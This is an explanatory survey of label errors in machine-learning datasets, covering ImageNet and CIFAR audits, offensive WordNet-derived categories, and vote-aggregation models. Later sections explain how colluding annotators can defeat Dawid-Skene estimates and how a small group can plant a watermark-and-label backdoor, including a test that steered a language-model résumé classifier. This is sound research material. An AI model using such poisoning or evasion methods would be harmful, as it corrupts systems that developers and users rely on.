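A label audit searches a finished dataset for wrong labels, so it measures how many false labels survive aggregation more directly than even an accurate count of bad workers could. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten widely used datasets, six of them image datasets. They concentrated on test sets, the labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to measure accuracy. Wrong labels in a test set affect a model's score but not the model itself.

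People could not check every label, so the researchers used a method called confident learning to find suspects. A classifier first predicted the class of each picture without having trained on that picture. For each class $j$, the software then calculated a threshold:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} p_j(x)$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of pictures labelled $j$, and $p_j(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $j$ for picture $x$. The threshold for "dog" is the classifier's average confidence in "dog" on pictures labelled "dog". If a picture labelled "cat" gets a "dog" probability at or above that threshold, the software counts it as a likely dog. Each class has its own threshold because the classifier is less sure about some classes than others.

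The software uses these counts to estimate how many labels in the dataset are wrong. If the estimate is 500, it flags the 500 pictures whose given label looks least likely compared with the best alternative.

Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged picture, next to examples of the given class and of the class the software suggested. They could choose the given label, the suggested label, both or neither. The researchers counted an error unless at least three of the five chose the given label. Across the ten datasets, workers confirmed an average of 51% of the suspects. The results for the image datasets were:

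| Dataset | Contents | Images | Suspects checked | Errors confirmed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos, 10 classes | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| Caltech-256 | Photos, 256 classes | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photos, 1,000 classes | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photos, 100 classes | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
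| QuickDraw | Doodles | 50.4 million | 2,500 (a sample) | 1,870 | 10.12% (estimated) |

QuickDraw, which has the highest error rate, consists of drawings by players of an online game who were asked to draw a given word. A drawing may not match its label because the player drew something else as a joke, drew badly or gave up halfway. The audit's error rate includes all three cases and can't be broken down by cause.

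People checked only the pictures that the software flagged, so these rates leave out errors in the rest. To estimate how many errors the software missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures, spending an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers. They found a problem with 16% of the unflagged pictures. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true error rate was closer to 20% than to 6%.

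The 20% figure includes labels that are incomplete but not false. More than half of the problems in the unflagged pictures arose because the picture showed both the labelled object and something from another ImageNet class. If we leave these pictures out, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of the labels are wrong.

Northcutt and colleagues found that the errors were mostly systematic. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives examples such as a digital watch labelled "stopwatch" and a warplane labelled "projectile". Honest workers who confused similar things could have made these errors, but so could workers who clicked at random, because ImageNet's workers were only checking search results, and a search for "stopwatch" is much more likely to return a digital watch than a truck. To distinguish the two causes, an investigator would need to know who gave each answer and how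 that person answered other questions, which a dataset's final labels don't include.

### Does correcting the labels change which model is best?

Correcting the test labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers largely unchanged, but the order changed sharply on the 1,428 pictures for which most workers preferred the software's label to the original. When Northcutt and colleagues scored the classifiers on these pictures using the original labels, NASNet, a large network, came first and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, came last. With the corrected labels, ResNet-18 came first and NASNet came 29th. NASNet had reproduced the original wrong label on 19.6% of these pictures, compared with 6.5% for ResNet-18.

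Neither network had trained on these pictures, so neither could have memorised their labels. But both had trained on other ImageNet pictures, which people had labelled in the same way. NASNet may have learned the systematic mistakes in those labels and repeated them on new pictures. Northcutt and colleagues also suggest that designers may have favoured networks that scored well on the flawed test labels. Their audit could not distinguish between these explanations.

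The way the researchers selected the pictures may also have affected the ranking. They used a ResNet-50 network to find suspect labels in ImageNet, and every corrected label was a class it had proposed. This could favour networks that make similar predictions. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries came 2nd and 28th. The reversal disappeared when the researchers counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the model's top five guesses. They found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, but it rests on just 18 pictures.

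Northcutt and colleagues then calculated how common such pictures would have to be to affect the choice of model. They simulated test sets with fewer and fewer correctly labelled pictures, which raised the share of originally mislabelled ones. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected labels when that share rose from 2.9% to about 9%. A developer with noisier data than ImageNet's could therefore choose the worse model by trusting the uncorrected score. How often this happens depends on whether the 1,428 pictures are typical of label errors, which is doubtful given how the software found them.

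### Later audits

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough re-audit of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures. People and language models worked together to label the pictures and check for errors over repeated rounds. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, 33.3% of the pictures showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Many of the pictures therefore have no single correct label. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) needed pictures with exactly one valid original label and one valid corrected label, and could use only 30,908 of the 50,000.

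The new labels raised the measured accuracy of ordinary ImageNet classifiers by up to 1.2%, and that of multimodal language models (chatbots that can also process pictures) by 5–6%. The ordinary classifiers may have gained less because they had already learned the dataset's labelling patterns, including its mistakes. Correcting labels could therefore change how the two kinds of model rank against each other, even though it hardly affected the ranking of the 34 older classifiers.

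Errors in ImageNet's training set affect a classifier's behaviour more than errors in its validation set, but the training set is more than 20 times larger and much harder to check. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes an earlier audit that checked the training labels against a classifier's predictions, without any human involvement. About 90% of the labels matched. The remaining 10% includes the classifier's mistakes as well as wrong labels. Some of the 90% could also be wrong, because a classifier trained on many labels with the same mistake can learn to repeat it. Someone who planted enough consistent false labels could escape an audit in the same way.

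*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that AI judges missed almost all the label errors that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a test set of pictures that an earlier classifier had failed to recognise. Test sets built this way tend to include wrong labels, because a model that correctly identifies a mislabelled picture appears to fail. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates that nearly one in ten questions in POPE, a newer test of whether models can tell what objects are in a picture, has a wrong or ambiguous answer. One ambiguous case is a dining table mostly hidden under plates.

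### ImageNet Roulette and the person categories

The audits above take the list of classes as given and check whether each picture is in the right one. In September 2019 a website called ImageNet Roulette drew attention to the list itself. The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen built it to show how ImageNet categorised people. Visitors uploaded a photograph, and the site displayed the class a classifier chose for each face. Some people got harmless labels, while others got racial slurs or "rape suspect".

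The full ImageNet had 2,832 categories of people, some of them named with insults. The names came from WordNet, which includes insults among its nouns, although a visitor might reasonably have suspected trolls of tampering with the data. Crowd workers could attach an insult to a face only by accepting a picture for a class that was already on the list.

Many of the categories also required workers to judge something a photograph can't show. Nobody can tell from a face whether someone is a kleptomaniac or a hypocrite, so even a conscientious worker had little basis for choosing a label.

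The classifier then had to choose one of these categories for every face, even when none of them fit. If the list has no neutral option such as "person, nothing else known", an ordinary portrait can easily get an insulting label without anyone deliberately giving a false answer.

Most ImageNet classifiers could not have produced these outputs, because they train on the standard set of 1,000 classes, only three of which describe people: scuba diver, baseball player and bridegroom. Crawford and Paglen used the person categories from the full dataset to expose them.

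Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, including some of ImageNet's creators, reviewed ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020). Twelve graduate students judged whether each category name was offensive, sensitive or safe. They marked 1,593 (56%) as unsafe, either because the word was an insult or because applying it to a stranger could cause offence. The ImageNet team announced that it would remove these categories and their 600,040 pictures.

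Yang and colleagues then had crowd workers rate how easily each of the remaining 1,239 categories could be pictured. Only 158 scored at least four out of five, so most of the categories that were safe to use were still poor choices for an image classifier. The researchers traced the problem to WordNet's outdated vocabulary and to the attempt to find pictures for every word in it. They did not look for saboteurs among the workers, so they can't rule out that some had accepted insulting matches for fun.

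### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built 80 Million Tiny Images by copying 53,464 nouns from WordNet and using software to download pictures for each noun from search engines. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that the nouns included racist and misogynistic slurs, with pictures attached to them. Crowd workers could not have been responsible for these labels, because they took no part in labelling the dataset.

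The creators withdrew the dataset in June 2020 and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. They explained that the offensive content came from automated collection using a list of WordNet nouns. They decided against cleaning the dataset by hand because it was so large and its 32-by-32-pixel pictures were often too small for people to recognise. Any classifier trained on all the nouns could have learned to output the slurs, but the creators withdrew the dataset because of its contents, not because of how a particular classifier behaved.

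CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images and remain in use. Their creators chose short lists of ordinary classes, such as "cat" and "truck", and paid people to remove pictures that did not match their class.

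## What theory predicts for random and for coordinated false labels

Audits measure how many labels are wrong, but two datasets with the same noise rate can produce very different classifiers, depending on whether the wrong labels are scattered or agree with one another. Simple probability shows how large the difference is.

### When the true class stops being the most common label

The cross-entropy loss over many similar pictures of cats, each with one label, is lowest when the classifier gives each class a probability equal to that class's share of the labels. If 60% of the labels are "cat", the classifier should give "cat" a probability of 60%, and its answer will be "cat". The answer becomes wrong only when some other label is more common than "cat".

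With symmetric noise at rate $\tau$ and $c$ classes, "cat" keeps a share of $1-\tau$ and each wrong class gets $\tau/(c-1)$. The true class stays ahead while

$$1-\tau > \frac{\tau}{c-1}, \quad\text{which means}\quad \tau < \frac{c-1}{c}$$

With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the correct label remains the most common as long as the noise rate $\tau$ is below 90%. At a noise rate of 80%, for example, 20% of the labels on cat images are still "cat", while each wrong class has only 8.9%. If the wrong labels are all the same class, that class has a share of $\tau$, and the limit falls to 50%.

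Random clickers can't cross the 90% limit, because some of their clicks are right by chance. Even if everyone clicked at random, the noise rate would only just reach it. But random clicks do help a group that has agreed on a false answer. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the labels are random clicks, a share $\beta$ are "dog" labels from the group, and the rest are right. The clicks add equally to every class, so "cat" stays ahead only while

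$$\beta < \frac{1-\alpha}{2}$$

Without random clicks, the group needs half of the labels. If 40% of the labels are random clicks, it needs only 30%.

These limits assume plenty of data. With few similar pictures, a wrong class can receive more labels than the true class by chance at a much lower noise rate. Suppose the noise rate is 40% and the classifier has 25 similar pictures. If all the wrong labels are for the same class, that class gets more labels than the true class about 15% of the time. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine classes, the chance that any of those classes gets at least as many labels as the true class is below 0.1%.

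The limits also assume that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the image. If 2% of the cats in a dataset are hairless and annotators label every hairless cat "dog", the noise rate for cats is only 2%, but the classifier will learn to call hairless cats dogs.

The 50% limit holds only for pictures whose true class is clear. Suppose a blurred picture has a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a dog. If annotators label 30% of cats "dog" and label every dog correctly, pictures like this one will be labelled "cat" 49% of the time and "dog" 51% of the time, so a noise rate of 30% for cats is enough to change the classifier's answer. Symmetric noise below its limit never changes which class gets the most labels, even for blurred pictures.

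### What a majority vote can correct

Aggregation can remove many errors before training. Suppose three people each label a picture in a two-class task, and each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three honest workers are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If a fifth of all answers are random clicks, the probability $p$ that an answer is right falls from 0.8 to 0.74, because half of those clicks are right. If a fifth are deliberately false, $p$ falls to 0.64.

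| Source of the answers | One answer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest workers only | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| One-fifth random clicks | 74.0% | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| One-fifth deliberately false | 64.0% | 70.5% | 74.9% |

Collecting more votes makes the majority label more likely to be right as long as $p$, the probability that a single answer is correct, is above one-half. Random answers can't push $p$ below one-half, but deliberately wrong answers do once they make up more than 37.5% of the total. Collecting more votes then makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

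In a two-class task, workers who deliberately mislabel an image all give the same label without coordinating, because there is only one wrong class. In a ten-class task, two such workers who pick wrong classes at random agree only one time in nine, so they have to agree on a class beforehand to outvote an honest worker reliably.

Colluders do the most damage when they can also choose which pictures they label. Suppose 1,000 pictures need three answers each, and a group supplies 600 of the 3,000 answers. If its members give all three answers for 200 pictures, all 200 get the label they want. Honest workers label the other 800, so 71.7% of all the labels are right, slightly more than the 70.5% in the table, where the false answers fall at random. A project that measured only the overall error rate would notice nothing unusual, even if the group had mislabelled every hairless cat in the dataset.

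The group could make even more labels wrong by casting two votes on each of 300 pictures, since two votes decide the label. Only 62.7% of all the labels would then be right.

Random assignment makes this much harder. A group that supplies a fifth of the answers would give all three answers on only 0.8% of the pictures, and at least two on 10.4%. Random assignment protected reCAPTCHA in the same way, and the group's share there was far smaller.

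### Estimating who is reliable

In the Dawid-Skene model, the annotators' confusion matrices and the true labels are both unknown and have to be estimated together. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which starts with provisional labels, such as those from a majority vote. The software uses these labels to estimate how often each annotator gives each answer for each class, then uses these rates to recalculate how likely each class is for each picture. It repeats both steps until the results settle.

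If $d_k$ is the share of pictures in class $k$, and $A_m(a_m \mid k)$ is the probability that annotator $m$ gives the answer $a_m$ when the true class is $k$, then

$$P(k \mid a_1,\dots,a_M) \propto d_k \prod_{m=1}^{M} A_m(a_m \mid k)$$

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common. An annotator who is right 90% of the time answers "cat", and two who are right 60% of the time answer "dog". Under the model, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144, if the image shows a cat, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036, if it shows a dog. The model therefore gives "cat" a probability of 80%, although the majority said "dog". Adding an annotator who clicks at random would multiply both figures by 0.5 and leave the 80% unchanged.

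The model needs many answers from each annotator, since a confusion matrix for ten classes has 100 entries. It can't be used to judge anonymous annotators who label only a few pictures. Whether the crowd as a whole is honest also can't be determined from the answers. In a two-class task, a crowd that is right 80% of the time and a crowd that is wrong 80% of the time produce the same pattern of agreement with "cat" and "dog" swapped, so the model has to assume that annotators are mostly right.

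Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, worked out how many answers a project needs when it doesn't know who is reliable. They considered two-class tasks and gave each worker a single probability $p$ of being right, the same for every task. They measured the quality of the crowd by

$$q = E[(2p-1)^2]$$

where $E$ is the average over workers. For a worker who is equally accurate on both classes, $(2p-1)^2$ is the same as Raykar and Yu's spammer score. If every worker is either always right or clicking at random, $q$ is simply the share who are always right.

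To bring the share of wrong labels down to $\varepsilon$, the number of answers per picture must grow in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{q}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Karger and colleagues proved that their algorithm achieves this rate and that, for the least favourable crowd of a given quality, no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Halving $q$ doubles the number of answers needed. Reducing the target error from 1% to 0.01% also doubles it, because the logarithm doubles.

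A plain majority vote can need far more than $1/q$ votes per image, where $q$ is the share of workers who are always right. If the rest answer at random, the true answer's expected lead after $n$ votes is $nq$, while chance moves the lead by about $\sqrt{n}$. The lead therefore becomes reliable only when $n$ is well above $1/q^2$. With one reliable worker in ten, $1/q$ is 10 and $1/q^2$ is 100.

The algorithm assigns pictures to workers at random and gives more weight to people whose other answers match the weighted opinion of the crowd. It excludes the answer being weighed so that an answer can't raise its own weight. The guarantee also requires enough overlap between workers. If each picture gets $\ell$ answers and each worker labels $r$ pictures, $(\ell-1)(r-1)q^2$ must be more than one. With $q$ at 0.1, 11 answers per picture and 11 pictures per worker give exactly one, just short of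 the requirement.

Karger and colleagues also found that choosing each worker's pictures based on earlier answers doesn't improve the rate. They assumed that workers come and go, so a project can't find the good ones and keep giving them work.

The guarantees hold only for crowds that fit the model. Ibrahim and colleagues compare the share of wrong labels on three datasets from Mechanical Turk workers:

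| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Karger, Oh and Shah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two bird species apart in pictures | 21.3% | 12.0% | 11.1% |
| Judging whether documents are relevant to a search | 34.9% | 30.0% | 52.0% |
| Judging whether one text follows from another | 10.3% | 7.3% | 39.8% |

Karger and colleagues' algorithm did best of the three on the birds but was worse than a coin toss on the documents. One likely reason is that it uses a single accuracy for each worker and is designed for tasks assigned evenly and at random, while real workers find some classes harder and choose how many tasks to do.

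### Why collusion defeats these estimates

Both methods assume that annotators make errors independently, so they count each matching answer as new evidence. Suppose a task has two equally common classes and two independent annotators are each right 80% of the time. When they agree, their answer is right 94% of the time. If the second annotator copies the first, their shared answer is right only 80% of the time, but the model still gives 94%.

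The Dawid-Skene procedure can even rate an honest worker as less accurate than workers who collude to give false answers. Suppose three people label the same 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs. One is honest and right 80% of the time, while the other two have agreed to always give the false answer. The colluders win every vote, so the provisional labels are all false. Measured against these labels, the colluders have an error rate of 0% and the honest worker has an error rate of 80%. The procedure then treats the honest worker's "cat" as evidence for "dog". Repeating the steps changes nothing, because the labels and the estimated error rates are already consistent with each other.

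If independent honest workers outnumbered the colluders on most pictures, the same procedure would identify the colluders as liars. Colluders can avoid detection by lying rarely. A colluder who labels 95 pictures correctly and gives the group's false answer on the other five has a measured accuracy of 95%, so the model gives great weight to those five lies. If several colluders do this on the same five pictures, the model is less likely to choose the honest answers.

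Some methods drop the assumption that annotators are independent. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models that sort annotators into groups whose answers are strongly correlated, combine the answers within each group, and then combine the groups' results. A group of ten would then have an influence closer to one annotator's than to ten's. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, this approach beat both majority voting and the ordinary Dawid-Skene model. The groups in these models represent, for example, people with similar training, so the simulation doesn't show how well the method would work against colluders who try to hide their connection.

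### Accurate on average, but sensitive to small changes

The limits at the start of this discussion apply to a classifier that learns the most common label among similar pictures. A large neural network can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still classify most new pictures correctly, which is called "benign overfitting".

It is possible because the classifier can give the wrong answer in only a tiny region around each mislabelled picture. A new picture rarely falls inside one of these regions. But someone who is allowed to change the new picture slightly may be able to move it into one. Researchers measure this risk by the adversarial error, the share of images for which some small change produces a wrong answer:

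$$R_\rho(f) = P\big(\text{some } z \text{ within distance } \rho \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(z) \neq f^*(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a random image, $f$ is the classifier, $f^*$ gives the true class, and $\rho$ is the largest distance allowed between $x$ and the altered image. This distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel.

An invented example shows how a classifier can be accurate and still have high adversarial error. Suppose pictures fall into 1,000 equally common clusters, each so tight that a change of size $\rho$ can turn any picture in it into any other. With 100,000 training pictures and a random noise rate of 1%, each cluster has about 100 training pictures and a 37% chance of containing no wrong labels. With a million, that chance falls to about 0.004%. In this example, more data makes a classifier that fits every label easier to attack, because a change of size $\rho$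 can turn nearly any new picture into a mislabelled training picture, even though 99% of the labels are right.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a general version of this. They assumed that much of the data lies in a limited number of small regions, each with a fair share of the data and only one class. They also assumed that annotators flip each label at random with a fixed probability. If the training set is large enough, any classifier that fits every label is vulnerable throughout these regions. For the invented example, their formula requires about 1.15 million pictures to give this result with 99% certainty.

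They tested the idea on MNIST. In a simplified version, they made 4,000 training pictures by adding random pixel noise to one picture of a "0" and one of a "1", then flipped some of the labels. With the most pixel noise, ordinary test error stayed close to zero over a range of label noise rates while adversarial error rose sharply. With little pixel noise, the training pictures were so alike that the network couldn't memorise the wrong labels, and both errors stayed low. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error also grew much faster than ordinary error as the share of random labels rose.

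Sanyal and colleagues then looked at how the network represented the simplified pictures internally, and found that most successful attacks had moved a picture close to mislabelled training examples of the other class, as the theory predicts. Stopping training after 20 updates protected the network, which by then had fitted the true labels but not the wrong ones. Far fewer attacks worked at that point than after 160 updates.

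Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on pictures altered to fool it, reduced memorisation. When 15% of MNIST's training pictures (about 9,000) had random labels, an ordinary network fitted the whole training set. An adversarially trained network got 997 training pictures wrong, 994 of which had random labels, so it apparently still fitted most of the random labels. Sanyal and colleagues also found that removing wrong labels was not enough to make a network robust to altered pictures, so wrong labels are not the only cause of this vulnerability.

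Real images may not lie in neat regions that each contain one class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a result without that assumption. It covers any distribution of images within a bounded range and any classifier that fits every label. Let $N$ be the number of regions of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover all possible images. With probability $1-\delta$, at least a quarter of images are vulnerable once the number of training pictures reaches

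$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\tau}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

Because this result is so general, it requires an enormous $N$. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that MNIST would need more than $10^{784}$ pictures, although experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also proved that no guarantee covering all classifiers and all data can be much better, because some classifiers can fit a huge number of wrong labels and remain robust. The vulnerability of real networks must therefore depend on something else, probably the kinds of class boundaries they tend to learn. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that a network may fit a wrong label by giving the wrong answer over a much wider region than necessary. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, published in 2024, describes a theoretical case in which fitting the noise makes the learned model highly vulnerable even though the true rule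 is robust.

Random label errors can make a classifier almost as vulnerable to adversarial image changes as planned errors can. Paleka and Sanyal compared symmetric noise with an attacker who chooses which pictures to mislabel. With a somewhat larger dataset and twice the permitted image change, random errors produce at least half as much adversarial error as the attacker does. Choosing the pictures gains the attacker little because random errors eventually land near almost every common kind of picture.

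Real annotators' mistakes seem to cause less adversarial error than symmetric noise. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on human labels for CIFAR-10, about 9% of them wrong, and CIFAR-100, about 40% wrong, until the networks fitted every label. Networks trained on the same rates of symmetric noise had more adversarial error on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. People had tended to mislabel unusual pictures, which have few close neighbours, so fitting a wrong label for one of them makes few other images vulnerable to attack. Random clickers mislabel ordinary pictures just as often as unusual ones, so their errors are closer to symmetric noise.

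### How small a group can steer a classifier

A group that wants a classifier to give a particular response needs a majority only among the images that share some feature, and it can choose a rare feature. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this idea. Its motivating examples are gig workers and consumers who coordinate to influence a company's software, but the mathematics also describes a backdoor.

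In their model, a share $\alpha$ of the people who supply data follow a common plan. Each member adds a signal to their example, such as a faint watermark on a picture, and changes its label to a target class. The plan's success $S$ is the probability that the trained classifier gives the target class to a new example with the signal. Let $\xi$ be the share of ordinary examples that already carry the signal, and let $\Delta$ be the target class's largest deficit, among those examples, against the most likely class. For a classifier that has learned the label frequencies perfectly,

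$$S \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

If one ordinary picture in 1,000 carries the signal and $\Delta$ is at its maximum of 1, a group needs to supply only 1% of the data to reach a success rate of 90%. If one in 10,000 carries it, 0.1% is enough. Hardt and colleagues corrected the terms for imperfectly trained classifiers in 2024, but those terms don't affect this example.

People who only label pictures have less power than people who contribute their own, because they have to use a feature that the pictures already contain, such as glasses. If the project assigns pictures at random and collects one label for each, a group with 1% of the labels gets only 1% of the faces with glasses. It would need about half of all the labels to succeed, however rare glasses were. A small group of labellers becomes dangerous when it can choose which pictures to label, as people who contribute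 their own images already can.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés, training a language model more than 2,000 times to sort them by ten skills. When participants could change both the text and the label, fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for a nearly perfect success rate. When they could change only the text, they needed a few hundred, because the model could learn the association only from résumés that already had the target label. Randomising the labels of other résumés lowered the number needed. This agrees with the formula, since random labels reduce $\Delta$, and with the earlier calculation in which random clicks helped a group that had agreed on "dog".

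The experiments used text, so the figure of 100 doesn't carry over to images. But Hardt and colleagues note that earlier measurements of backdoors in image classifiers produced similarly shaped curves, with success rising quickly at first and then levelling off.

In a later paper, *Sync or Sink*, Karan and Vincent (2025) found that members who carry out the plan inaccurately can reduce the group's success from 100% to just under 60%. In one comparison, a group twice as large but with four times as much inaccuracy did worse than the smaller one. A second group with its own plan can also interfere. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports experiments on language classification and recommendation where, in some cases, a group that succeeded almost every time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time once another group was active.

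A group also has to judge in advance whether it is large enough to succeed. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives bounds on success that members can calculate from their pooled data and the total number of contributors. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends such bounds to several groups with only partial knowledge of one another's sizes and plans.

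## Experiments with randomly assigned labels

To see what random clicking does to a classifier, researchers take a dataset with good labels, replace some of the labels with random ones or add random labels, and train a network on the result. They know which labels are wrong, so they can measure the effect, which nobody could do for Google Image Labeler. Every random label goes into the training data, with no gold questions or majority vote to catch it.

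### Memorising labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training picture in CIFAR-10 (50,000 pictures) and ImageNet (1.28 million) a class drawn at random. Each picture kept its random label throughout training, and the researchers used the same training settings as for the true labels.

| Dataset and network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
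|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 95.2% | 0.11% | 59.8% |

The networks reproduced nearly all of the random labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Training took only a little longer than with true labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples, each described by $d$ numbers, if it has $2n+d$ weights. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it, that is about 102,000 weights, while their small Inception network had 1.65 million.

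A developer therefore can't conclude from high training accuracy that the labels are right. The usual precautions against memorisation have little effect. On ImageNet, training accuracy on random labels was still 88–91% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). AlexNet on CIFAR-10 was an exception, failing to fit the random labels when trained with weight decay.

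The result also undermined a popular explanation of why networks do well on new pictures, which is that they can only learn simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis, points out that a network limited to simple rules should have failed to fit random labels.

Zhang and colleagues then tried milder corruption on CIFAR-10, replacing each label with a random class with probability $p$. The random class could be the right one, so $p = 50\%$ means a noise rate of 45%. At every level, the networks fitted all the training labels. Test error rose steadily with $p$ to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate levels, the networks learned what they could from the correct labels and memorised the wrong ones.

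Training on random labels can teach a network something useful about pictures. For *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), researchers trained networks on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and then retrained them on new pictures. The initial training sometimes helped, but it hurt when the later layers had become too specialised in the random labels.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

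Networks learn correct and random labels at different speeds. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times, each time starting from different random weights and making one pass through the data. With real data, the network got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, which suggests it was learning patterns that many examples share. With random data, examples differed much less in difficulty.

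They then replaced 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Accuracy on new pictures peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels, then fell as they memorised the wrong ones. This fits the zigzag described earlier, in which neighbouring pictures first pull a mislabelled picture towards its true class. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026), every network tested also learned the correctly labelled examples before the mislabelled ones. Networks that are too small may never memorise the wrong labels. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that small networks fitted mostly the correct labels and reproduced almost none of the wrong ones.

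Early stopping takes advantage of this order. The developer checks accuracy on a separate validation set during training and keeps the weights from the moment when it was highest. The validation labels may contain random errors too, but these needn't spoil the method. If a network's true accuracy is $a$ and the validation labels have symmetric noise at rate $\tau$ over $c$ classes, its measured accuracy is on average

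$$a(1-\tau) + (1-a)\frac{\tau}{c-1}$$

With ten classes and 40% label noise, a network with a true accuracy of 90% scores 54.4% on the noisy validation labels, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 48.9%. Both scores are far too low, but the better network still scores higher, so a large enough validation set will show roughly when true accuracy peaks.

Measured accuracy is misleading when people agree on the same false labels. If a group has labelled every hairless cat "dog" in both the training and validation sets, the measured accuracy goes up when the network learns to classify hairless cats as dogs.

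Early stopping also helps less when there is little noise to memorise. With the original labels and no other measures against overfitting, Zhang and colleagues could have raised ImageNet accuracy from 59.8% to 63.2% by stopping at the best moment, but they saw no benefit on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet gain is probably slightly overstated, because they chose the best moment using the test images. Another option is to slow memorisation. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout did this best among the techniques they compared, with little loss of accuracy on correctly labelled data.

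### Diluting correct labels with random ones

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported results that seem to conflict with those of Zhang's experiments a year earlier. They kept every correct label and added randomly labelled examples.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Share of all labels that are wrong | Best accuracy on clean test pictures |
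|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 70% (top five guesses) |

The MNIST noise rate is just below the theoretical limit of 90% for ten classes. For a given digit, about 10.9% of the labels were right and each wrong class had about 9.9%, so a lead of one percentage point was enough for the network to learn the digits. The ImageNet task was much easier in this respect, since the right label was about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one. The ImageNet network's 70% score is also lenient, because an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's first five guesses.

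The networks needed enough clean examples to do this. On MNIST, reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 clean labels with ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 with 50. This fits the earlier reasoning about majority votes. With $n$ clean labels and $\alpha$ random ones for each, the true class leads by about $n$ labels and chance moves the counts by about $\sqrt{\alpha n}$, so $n$ has to grow roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. Rolnick and colleagues measured slightly faster growth.

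Batch size and learning rate also affected how much random labels reduced accuracy. A training program averages the weight changes computed from a batch of pictures before each update. The changes from random labels point in all directions and largely cancel out, while those from correct labels point the same way. Rolnick and colleagues tried batches of 32 to 256 pictures on MNIST, and noise reduced accuracy less with the larger batches. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect, and accuracy then stopped falling as the noise increased. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the best rate was lower for noisier data. The researchers chose the best of several rates separately for each noise level, so someone who used the same rate throughout would probably get worse results.

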